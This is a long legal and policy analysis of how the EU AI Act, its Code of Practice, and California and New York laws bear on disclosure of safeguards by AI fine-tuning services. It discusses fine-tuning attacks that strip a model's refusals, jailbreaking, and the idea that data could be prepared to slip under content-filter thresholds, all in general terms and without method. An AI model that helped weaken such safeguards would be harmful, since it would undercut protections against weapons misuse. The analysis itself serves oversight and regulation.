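# What transparency laws require of AI fine-tuning services

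## What is a fine-tuning service, and what could a law make it disclose?

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A firm that wants a chatbot to answer in its house style, or to sort incoming claims by type, can gather a few hundred examples of the answers it wants and train an existing model on them, at a small fraction of the cost of building a new one. OpenAI's customer guide, *Model optimization*, gives the usual reasons to fine-tune: the model formats its answers consistently, prompts get shorter and cheaper, and a small model can learn one task well enough to replace a large one. AI developers and cloud companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer supplies the data, and the service runs the training and usually the finished model too.

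Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with making weapons. Microsoft reported in February 2026 that fine-tuning on small amounts of data can weaken such protections. The company that runs the fine-tuning service can do a good deal to prevent this, but whether it must disclose what it does is a newer question. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote all three mainly with developers of large models in mind, and a company that sells fine-tuning may or may not be one.

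### A tuning job, step by step

A trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on an example, compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Fine-tuning works the same way but with less data. Many services use a variant that needs fewer computing resources, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers added to them.

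Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, written for users of its Foundry cloud platform, describes the usual steps of a fine-tuning job. Suppose a software firm opens an account because it wants a model that answers support tickets. Microsoft lets only staff with an owner's role put the tuned model into use, which protects the firm from mistakes by its own employees. To guard against misuse by the firm itself, a service could vet customers by finding out who they are and what they want the model for before they can tune anything. Some tuning is already restricted. In May 2026, Microsoft released one form of tuning for OpenAI's GPT-5 as "gated" (Microsoft, 2026), though the restriction may serve commercial purposes as well as safety.

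The firm then uploads its examples, each an exchange between a user and the model. Microsoft accepts as few as ten, suggests starting with 50 good ones, and recommends hundreds or thousands for a useful result. Software immediately checks that the file has the right format and is smaller than 512 megabytes.

Content screening comes next. In late 2025, Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* described an automatic filter that checks the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. If the filter finds material above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer gets a message listing the offending categories and pays nothing. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft does not state the thresholds there, and it lists no separate category for biological weapons or cyberattacks, which are among the harms that most worry lawmakers who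 write frontier AI laws.

Training takes minutes to hours. A service can build a safeguard into this step too, for instance by adding safety examples to the customer's data. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists this as a known defence, along with filtering the data, testing the tuned model and moderating its answers in use.

Once training ends, Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers come up too often. It keeps only the verdict from each evaluation, deployable or not deployable, so it would have little from the evaluation to show a regulator who later asked why a particular model passed. Google Cloud's December 2025 guide to tuning Gemini models described tests of how well the tuned model does its task but mentioned no safety test. Google may well run one, but readers can't tell from the guide, and a disclosure law could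 require Google to say. Passing a safety test is also limited evidence that a model is safe, since *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that a harmful job can get through both the data filter and the test of the model.

The last step is deployment, which has no fixed end. The firm sends tickets to its model, and the service can monitor and filter the inputs and outputs. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced a new tool for this in November. Apps with many users can attach an anonymous identifier to each user, so that Google can trace abuse to one person without cutting off the whole project. The announcement covers Gemini in general and does not mention tuned models. If a customer takes the tuned weights and runs them on its own machines, the service can no longer monitor the model.

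### Vendors, hosts and customers

Google is a closed-model vendor for Gemini because it tunes its own model for customers without releasing the weights. On 20 November 2026, Google Cloud made tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Its tuning announcements that autumn covered only the Gemini 3 generation, although Google was already selling several Gemini 4 models. So the model customers can tune may not be the vendor's most capable one, which matters under laws that impose their strictest duties only on the largest models.

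OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business. It closed its self-serve platform to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

An open-weight host tunes or runs models whose weights others have released for download. Google does this too. In June 2026 Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* described a service for tuning models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. That spring, Microsoft's Foundry offered similar tuning in preview for another Llama model, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and an open-weight model from OpenAI. Microsoft's description of its safety checks mentions only OpenAI's closed GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, so a customer who tunes Llama on Foundry cannot tell from it whether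 the same checks apply.

Microsoft also represents a mixed case, the cloud company that tunes another firm's closed model. It hosts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on its own servers and tunes it for its own customers. Under the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, existing customers can keep training GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027. Everyone else can train it only until the base model retires, which was then set for October 2026. OpenAI's own customers lose the option in January 2027, so for some months Microsoft may be tuning a closed model that OpenAI no longer tunes through its own platform. During those months, a law that makes only the developer disclose fine-tuning safeguards would cover OpenAI but not Microsoft, the company running the jobs.

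The customer of a fine-tuning service supplies the data and uses the tuned model. For example, Optimizely, which sells software for testing variants of websites, tuned a model built by Microsoft AI, the division that develops Microsoft's own models. Microsoft sells tuning of its own models, OpenAI's closed models and open-weight models, and its legal position may differ for each.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" to mean anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a foundation model that someone else built. In a hosted fine-tuning job, either the customer or the host could count as the one who modified the model, because the customer picks the data and the host owns the machines and performs the training. Statutes have the same difficulty, and the EU's answer depends on who is the "provider", which has its own legal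 definition.

There is a practical reason not to put every duty on the customer. Williams and colleagues point out that customers are many and varied, and often have too little access to the model to find or fix a problem. More than 18,000 organisations used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service by late 2023, up from about 1,000 early that year. Some customers weaken a model's protections without meaning to. But the original developer cannot foresee every change that others will make, and it has hardly any control over an open-weight model once the weights are released. Williams and colleagues conclude that original developers will need to have duties to limit the risks of later modification, and that duties on those who modify models may also be justified where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

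### Having a safeguard and telling someone about it

Around October 2025, a customer complained in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked* that the company's system had rejected a training file as unsafe. The customer insisted that the data was clean, asked what had triggered the block, and said OpenAI had never clearly explained it. This one-sided account is weak evidence about the filter's quality, but it does show that a safeguard was operating and that at least one paying customer could not get an explanation of it.

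A law can impose four kinds of duty here, which are easy to confuse. First, it can require a company to have a safeguard. The AI Act does this when it makes providers of the most capable models evaluate them and protect them against intrusion, and a company can meet such a duty without disclosing anything. Second, it can require the company to report to a regulator. The report may be very detailed, but the public may never see it. Third, it can require the company to describe the safeguard to its customers, as the AI Act does for some technical information about general-purpose models. A business that builds on the model then learns something, but a journalist or an academic does not. Fourth, it can require the company to publish the information so that anyone can read it. California's law requires the largest developers to publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risk.

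None of these duties implies the others. If a statute required only publication, a service could comply by announcing that it screens no data, and any pressure to screen would have to come from its customers and critics. A company may also publish voluntarily. Microsoft publicly discloses how its data filter works on an open website, but that doesn't prove a law required it to, and if none did, Microsoft could take the page down at any time.

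Publishing a filter's exact threshold could let someone prepare data that stays under it, so a company has a fair argument for keeping that number from the public. The argument is much weaker against telling a regulator in confidence, and it hardly applies to basic facts, such as whether the service tests tuned models at all and for which kinds of harm. An honest customer needs those facts to decide what further testing to do.

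### How the laws measure a model

The AI Act and the two state laws sort models by the amount of computing used to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large values. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", which brings heavier duties. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

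Engineers estimate the computing used in training with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a fragment of text, about four characters of English on average. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which comes to 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the weights afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those in use count.)

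By the formula, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, somewhat below the European threshold. If a customer then tunes it on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, the tuning processes 15 million tokens and takes 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the original compute. A file at Microsoft's limit of 512 megabytes would hold about 130 million tokens, and one pass through it would still use only about a hundred-thousandth of the original compute. LoRA lowers the compute further, to nearer 4 FLOP than 6 per parameter per token, because the computer skips the updates to the frozen weights.

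Fine-tuning also typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training in work cited by Williams and colleagues. Compute is a poor guide to the risk of fine-tuning, although legislators have good reasons to use it, since a developer can calculate it before training begins and an inspector can check it afterwards. A job that uses far too little compute to count under these measures can still change what a model refuses to do, and a rule that covers only those who add a large amount of compute will exclude nearly every customer of a commercial service.

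What each of these laws requires of a fine-tuning service therefore depends on which companies it binds, which models it covers, who must receive the information, and how detailed the information must be. A law can bind the company that built a model but not the company that tunes it. It can cover a developer's largest model while customers are tuning a smaller one. It can require companies to send the information to an office in Brussels, where customers will not see it. If the wording is loose enough, a company might comply with a single sentence saying that it screens training data for harmful content, which is less than Microsoft already publishes on its website.

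## What must every provider of a general-purpose model disclose under the EU AI Act?

Article 53 of the AI Act sets out the basic disclosure duties of every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must prepare technical documents for the regulator, supply documents to firms that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties explicitly covers safeguards on customer tuning, though a few phrases in the article and its annexes come close. A regulator who wanted to ask a company about its tuning service would have to start from those phrases.

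### Models, providers and the market

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many kinds of system or application. This definition has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative test. A model meets it if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation used 63 times that amount.

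There are exceptions both ways. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a smaller model is general-purpose if it can do many different things. But most chatbot models that companies sell tuning for probably qualify.

A provider is any person or body that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market when a company first offers it through a cloud service, a website chatbot, or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the vendor's servers. A vendor that sells access to its own closed model in the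 EU is therefore a provider, even if the weights never leave its servers and its head office is outside the EU. When a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the developer is the provider.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The later deadline helps tuning services, since the models customers can tune are often not a vendor's newest. The Commission will base its enforcement on its guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

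### What the regulator can ask to see

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, first requires providers to write technical documentation and keep it current. The documentation must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations. The AI Office and national authorities receive it only if they request it, and they must keep it confidential.

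*Annex XI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum that every provider must document. Providers must describe the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, distribution methods, architecture, number of parameters and licence. They must also describe the training methods, main design choices, data, compute and energy consumption.

The acceptable use policy, which tells customers what they may not do with a model, is the most obvious place to address tuning. A provider could use it to forbid training the model to help make weapons. But the annex doesn't require the policy to cover tuning, and providers don't have to document how they enforce it. A provider that forbids harmful tuning but never looks at a training file could therefore hand over the same document as one that screens every file.

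The item on training data covers "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)" and measures to detect unsuitable data sources. Microsoft's automatic check of customers' files is a filter of this kind. The provider would have to describe the filter if a customer's file counted as training data for the provider's own model.

Whether a provider's documentation must cover fine-tuning depends on who modifies the model. The European Commission treats any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the provider must keep its documentation up to date throughout. Separate rules apply to development by anyone else. For fine-tuning through an API, a footnote in the Commission's guidelines lists control of the weights as a factor that may be important in deciding who modified the model. A closed-model vendor keeps that control, so one can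 argue that the vendor is the modifier, that each fine-tuning job is part of its model's lifecycle, and that its documentation must therefore cover the data filter.

The argument is plausible but open to challenge. The customer chooses the data and wants the result for its own purposes, so the work hardly seems to be done on the provider's behalf. If the argument held, a vendor would also have to keep updating one model's documents for thousands of datasets it did not choose. The Commission has said only that the question needs case-by-case assessment, and a vendor that left its filter out of the documentation would have a good defence.

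### "Including alignment and fine-tuning"

Annex XI does use the word fine-tuning, in a second part that applies only to systemic-risk models. Their providers must describe in detail, where applicable, the "measures put in place for the purpose of conducting" adversarial testing, and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". (Adversarial testing means attacking a model deliberately to find its weaknesses, and alignment here means training it to behave as its developer intends.)

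Taken alone, those words could cover customers' tuning. A closed-model vendor conducts the tuning on its own machines, and a data filter is arguably one of the measures it has put in place to do so. The phrase is not expressly limited to work the provider does for itself or before release.

The surrounding text, however, suggests that the annex means the provider's own fine-tuning. Article 53 describes the documentation as that "of the model, including its training and testing process", which seems to call for an account of how the provider made the model. The annex pairs fine-tuning with alignment, which is ordinarily the developer's job. The items on either side concern the provider's evaluations and the architecture of its system. The Act also deals separately with changes made by other people. Recital 109, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, limits the duties of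 someone who modifies a model to the modification itself.

The phrase is therefore better read as referring to the provider's own tuning. Under this item, a provider has to explain how it trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, but not how it stops customers from training those refusals away.

Even on the wider reading, the item would apply only to models with systemic risk, and it would do little to inform the public because the description goes to the AI Office on request. The Code of Practice also handles the item separately from the ordinary documentation. Its Transparency chapter, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers only the first part of Annex XI and leaves the second to the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic-risk models in much more detail.

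### What firms building on the model receive

A provider must give a different set of documents to "downstream providers", meaning firms that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. Not every tuning customer is a downstream provider. The software firm that tunes a model to answer support tickets probably is one, because it is building a system around the model, but a researcher who tunes a model only to study the effect may not be.

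The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information for downstream providers, which largely repeats the general items in Annex XI. They must be told the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policies, its licence, the size and format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of its training data. They must also receive a description of the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate the model. A vendor might mention its tuning tools there, but the item is about making the model work in a product. The list does not cover vetting customers, screening their data or testing tuned models, so the OpenAI customer who complained that a filter had rejected a clean file could not use it to get an explanation.

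The annex is only a minimum, because Article 53 also sets a general standard. The documents must give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations" and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Suppose a vendor knows from its own tests that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples will weaken its model's refusals. That is a limitation a firm would want to know about before tuning the model and releasing it to the public. This standard is probably the best argument in Article 53 for telling customers anything about the risks of tuning.

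The disclosure duty is easier to read as requiring a warning about the model than an account of what the vendor's service checks, and it lets the provider protect trade secrets. A vendor could warn that fine-tuning may affect safety and advise customers to test the result, without saying whether it runs any tests itself.

### The Code's documentation form

The Code of Practice sets out a way for providers to meet these requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, signatories complete a standard form for each model before placing it on the EU market and keep the documentation for at least ten years. They publish contact details so that the AI Office and downstream providers can request it. They should give downstream providers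 what they need within 14 days unless there is a legitimate reason for delay. The Code encourages signatories to publish the documentation but does not require it.

The *Model Documentation Form* has tick-boxes showing who is entitled to each entry. For instance, the AI Office gets the model's total number of parameters to two significant figures, while national authorities and downstream providers get a range. The form has no entry for safeguards on customer tuning. These are the entries that come nearest:

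| Entry | Who can receive it | What it could reveal about customer tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers | Rules for customers, if the policy covers tuning |
| Model dependencies | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers | Which earlier model the provider started from |
| Distribution channels | All three, but only the authorities see the level of access | Possibly that a tuning service exists |
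| Training process | AI Office, national authorities | The provider's own tuning |
| Data curation | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers | Filters on customers' files, if those count as training data |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data | AI Office, national authorities | The same, including checks for illegal content |

Of these entries, only the one on model dependencies mentions fine-tuning by name. It requires a company that made its model by tuning an earlier one to name the earlier model, but not to describe what later customers can do. The entry on distribution channels gives "weights-level access" and "black-box access" as examples. Hosted tuning fits neither well, since the customer changes the model's behaviour without holding the weights. A careful provider might add that customers can tune the model, so that the AI Office would know to ask about it.

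The sample answer for the training process also supports the narrower reading of Annex XI. It describes a process without customer involvement, in which the provider trains a model on a large collection of text and then trains it further on human preferences "to align the model with human values".

When the AI Office requests information from the form, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and ask only for entries strictly necessary for its task at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. Officials who want to know about a data filter will not find a ready-made answer in the form.

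### What anyone can read

Every provider must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used to train the model, following an AI Office template. This is the only one of the four duties in Article 53 that requires publication. Even if the summary somehow covered customers' files, it would describe the files and not the checks the provider ran on them. A customer can use so much compute that it becomes a provider itself, though the European Commission expects this only in exceptional cases. Its own summary then covers only the data it added.

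A provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, in particular for respecting rights holders who have opted out of data mining. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish this policy, though the Code encourages signatories to publish a summary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must also take technical measures against copyright-infringing outputs, including when another firm builds the model into its product. A customer's tuning could presumably weaken these measures too. The Code requires these copyright measures even from ordinary providers, but it does not require them to tell the public how well the measures work after tuning.

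### Open-source models

Providers of some openly released models are exempt from most of these duties. The exemption applies if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and the provider does not monetise it. These providers need not prepare the documentation for authorities or for downstream providers, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training-content summary, because releasing weights does not necessarily reveal much about the data behind them. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

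Publishing a model's weights is not enough to qualify for the open-source exemption. The European Commission would refuse it to a model whose licence allows only research use, or requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users. The Commission accepts proportionate, safety-oriented limits on use in areas where it would pose a significant risk to public safety, but expects anyone to be able to modify the model freely. A developer could probably forbid the use of its model for weapons work and keep the exemption. Forbidding customers to fine-tune away the model's refusals would be riskier, because it restricts modification.

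The exemption is based on the idea that an open release is already transparent. That is largely true of the model itself, since anyone can download and test it. But no one can tell from the weights whether a company offering to tune them vets its customers or screens their data. An exempt developer doesn't even have to give the authorities an acceptable use policy.

### The 2026 amendment

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act, mainly to simplify its rules and delay those for high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, does not change Article 53, the two annexes, or the definitions of provider, general-purpose AI model and placing on the market. Providers must therefore disclose the same information about their models under Article 53 as before.

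The amendment does change the standing of codes of practice. The Commission must assess whether a code covers the obligations in the Act and publish that assessment, but it can no longer approve a code through a formal implementing act. The amendment's recitals state that codes do not create a presumption of conformity. A European harmonised standard would create one, to the extent that it covers the duty in question. A provider can rely on an adequate code to show that it complies, but a completed form does not by itself establish compliance.

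The new wording of Article 25(4) could matter more to some tuning customers. It requires a company that supplies a model, tool or service used in a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with the system's provider, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A firm that tunes a model for a system that screens job applicants, one of the uses the Act classes as high-risk, could reasonably insist that the agreement cover how the tuning service tested the result. The information would stay between the two companies. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

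From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or a foreseeable result that reasonable safeguards do not prevent. The ban may lead companies to add safeguards, such as the refusal training and data cleaning mentioned in the recitals, but it does not require anyone to publish a description of them.

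The Commission could close the gap more simply by amending Annexes XI and XII, without waiting for another regulation. Article 53 lets it do this as technology develops, unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. It could add a requirement that providers offering tuning describe their safeguards to regulators and downstream providers. Requiring public disclosure would mean changing Article 53 itself.

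## What does the EU Code of Practice require when customers can fine-tune a systemic-risk model?

The AI Act places heavier duties on providers of the most capable models, and these duties extend to fine-tuning by customers. A provider that has signed the Code of Practice must tell the AI Office how it protects such a model against harmful tuning and where the protection falls short. It has to publish summaries at most, and in some cases it doesn't have to publish anything.

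### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

A model can enter this class in two ways. The Act presumes that a model matches the most advanced ones if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculation would have crossed that threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens of text. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

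Once a provider knows that a model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission. It may argue that the model is not among the most capable, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. Pointing to fine-tuning safeguards will not help because, according to the Commission, safety measures can make a systemic risk acceptable but generally do not change whether the model presents it.

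The Commission treats all versions that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run (the first and largest stage of training) as a single model, so the systemic-risk classification covers the whole family. That includes any version a vendor offers for tuning, even under a different name. Outsiders may be unable to tell which versions belong to the same family, because that can require technical details the provider has not published. A version released today may get the later deadline of August 2027 if its family was already on the market when the duties began.

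Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties on top of those in Article 53. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and its infrastructure against theft and intrusion. The duty to mitigate is broad enough to cover screening customers' training data, but the article does not mention tuning services or require providers to publish anything.

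### Who has signed, and what binds the rest

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* turns these duties into ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting as independent experts appointed by the Commission. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they had written for only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

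In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list was longer in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories, and the Commission does not explain the change on its page. Most current signatories probably have no systemic-risk model, so the Safety and Security chapter would have little practical effect on them.

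Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code. Alibaba is not on the list of signatories either. Microsoft has offered to tune models from both companies for its customers.

Article 55 binds a provider whether or not it signs the Code, and the Commission assesses whether a non-signatory's other means of complying are adequate. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that the Code informs this assessment. A non-signatory that had never tested its model against fine-tuning attacks would therefore probably have to explain why. The Commission would find it harder to insist on a published summary, because that commitment is in the Code but not in Article 55.

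The main advantage of signing is in how the Commission treats a company, since signing does not prove compliance. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). The Commission expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fall short, according to *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a summary by the digital-policy project CADE.

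### Protection against fine-tuning attacks

Measure 5.1, the chapter's clearest reference to fine-tuning, requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means getting round a model's refusals with cleverly written prompts. When choosing these mitigations, signatories must take into account how they release and distribute the model.

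Because of that last condition, Measure 5.1 requires quite different things of a company depending on how it makes its model available. If the company keeps the weights and sells no tuning, an outsider has to steal the model before attacking it by fine-tuning. If it offers a tuning service, any customer can try the attack, but the company can check the data, test the result and watch how the customer uses it. If it releases the weights, anyone can tune the model privately, and the company's only protection is whatever it has built into the model.

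The chapter's examples of mitigations include much of what a tuning service would use, such as limiting API access to vetted users and monitoring or filtering inputs and outputs. They also include filtering training data, but that example concerns data that might lead a model to behave badly, and the drafters may have been thinking only of the provider's own data. The examples do not include testing each tuned model before a customer can use it. None of them is compulsory. The signatory chooses its mitigations and has to justify them, and the chapter sets no minimum standard, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers after an attack.

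The wording is also weaker on accidental damage. The explicit references all concern adversaries, and "fine-tuning attack" would be an odd name for an insurer training a model on its sorted claims, even if the training happened to weaken the model's refusals. The chapter arguably covers accidental damage too, because a signatory must use "appropriate" mitigations and consider the probability that they will become less effective. But a company could write a full account of its defences against attackers and leave out what ordinary tuning does to its model.

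Appendix 1.3.3 makes tuning relevant to the earlier stage of identifying risks. It lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a potential source of systemic risk, along with release strategies and the number of business users. The list guides the signatory's analysis, and a company that sells tuning would have trouble explaining why it had not considered guardrail removal.

Appendix 3 requires signatories to test whether their mitigations work, including under fine-tuning attacks, using at least state-of-the-art techniques. They must also match the relevant misusers' ability to draw out what the model can do. If the scenario is a customer who tunes away refusals to get help with a pathogen, the testers would have to try this themselves, presumably through the tuning service with its filters on, to find out whether the filters stop it.

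The more a signatory's safety case relies on mitigations, the more testing the signatory must do. A light test may be enough for a model that lacks the biological knowledge to help with a weapon, because removing its refusals adds little risk. But if the model is dangerous without its refusals, a signatory that lets customers alter them needs strong evidence that its safeguards work.

Companies may not yet test this thoroughly. GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk have focused on standard external deployment and have less consistently covered other arrangements that may change the risk. Its example is trusted access programmes, which give selected users different access to a model. Evaluations seem likely to cover tuning services less consistently too, though GovAI's finding does not establish that.

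### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places a systemic-risk model on the market. Under Measure 7.3, the report must describe all the safety mitigations the signatory has implemented, how they meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations. Because Measure 5.1 includes robustness to fine-tuning attacks, a signatory that sells fine-tuning has to explain how its mitigations withstand those attacks. The chapter never uses the words "fine-tuning service", so including the service's data filter is an inference, but a signatory would find it hard to justify omitting the filter from a report that must cover "all" mitigations.

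The report must also contain the results of all evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Officials can ask for more samples. They could read some of the tuned models' answers instead of relying on a score, if the company tested tuned versions.

Measure 10.1 also requires a more detailed description of the mitigations and evaluations, which the signatory must keep for at least ten years after launch and provide on request. If a signatory's automatic tests of tuned models counted as evaluations under the chapter, the signatory would have to describe the tests and their results in detail, so keeping only a verdict, as Microsoft's service does, would not be enough.

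Martino Lena argues that the AI Office lacks an important kind of evidence because providers need not disclose, as decisions, their choices about what "safe" means or when to stop testing. This is somewhat overstated for signatories, who must justify in the Model Report why they consider the risks acceptable and how they decided to proceed, and who must keep track of "key decisions" for the AI Office under Measure 10.1. But each company still sets its own criteria, so officials might be unable to tell which of two vendors had stronger fine-tuning safeguards, even if both described them honestly and in full.

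### What the public and customers receive

Measure 10.2, which governs publication, is much weaker. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Model Reports and of their general framework for managing systemic risk only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would undermine a mitigation. The summary of a Model Report must describe the mitigations and the results of the risk assessment at a high level.

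The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the signatory decides first and the AI Office may disagree. It also sets no deadline for it. There is a decent argument that publication is necessary where customers can fine-tune a dangerous model, because it lets independent researchers look for weaknesses the company has missed. A company could answer that it already gives outside evaluators access to the model, which the chapter separately requires in most cases.

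Customers have no right to the Model Report and see only what the public sees, so they might not learn which checks were meant to prevent serious incidents. One of the chapter's recitals recognises that cooperation with firms that modify or build on a model is important and may involve agreements to share information. Signatories must tell these firms about any direct channels for reporting serious incidents.

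### A signatory opens tuning three months after launch

Suppose a signatory launches a new systemic-risk model in January 2027, sells access through its API, and in April starts letting business customers fine-tune the model. In the Model Report it gave the AI Office in January, the company assumed that customers would use the model unmodified. Does it have to update the report before it offers fine-tuning?

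Measure 7.6 governs updates but does not mention opening a fine-tuning service. Working out what the Code requires in that case takes several steps. The text states some of them, but a lawyer would have to argue for the others.

| Step | Basis | Text or inference |
|---|---|---|
| The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for acceptable risk is materially undermined | Measure 7.6 | Text |
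| A material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances is an example of such grounds | Measure 7.6 | Text |
| Letting customers tune the model is a change of this kind | Appendix 1.3.3 on release strategies and removal of guardrails | Inference |
| The change materially undermines the January case | What that case assumed | Inference from the facts |
| If a deliberate change to a model triggers the update, the company must finish the update and a full risk assessment before it makes the change available | Measure 7.6 | Text |
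| Opening tuning is a "deliberate change to a model" | Comparison with other changes in Measure 7.6 | Inference |
| The AI Office gets the updated report within five business days of its approval inside the company | Measure 7.7 | Text |

The company's best objection is that it has not changed the model, since the weights in April are the same as in January and only the terms of access differ. But Measure 7.6 lists "access to additional tools" as an example of what can materially change a model, and adding a search tool also leaves the weights the same. "Affordances" are roughly what a model's configuration and setting make possible, and a tuning service makes it possible to alter the model's refusals. The chapter's measures are also to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Assessing the model only after customers had begun tuning would serve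 that purpose badly.

The change may undermine the January case, depending on what the company wrote. If the case relied on the model refusing requests about weapons, the company should update the report before April, because it now sells a way to weaken those refusals. If the company had already tested the model with its refusals removed by tuning and found the risk acceptable, the case still holds. Measure 7.2 required the January report to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would fail. A company that already planned to sell tuning should have listed it, and opening the service would then be one of the measure's examples of grounds for an update.

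So on these facts, the better reading is that the update must come first, unless the January case did not depend on refusals. The company would reassess the risks with tuning available, add safeguards if it found the risks unacceptable, and assess them again. It might conclude that it should offer tuning only to vetted customers.

The AI Office would not have to approve any of this. It might not see the report before the first tuning job, because the company has five business days after its internal approval to submit the report and could open the service on the day of approval. The chapter also allows a delay of up to 15 business days "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model", if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report. It is unclear whether a company could use that delay for a new service on a model already on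 sale.

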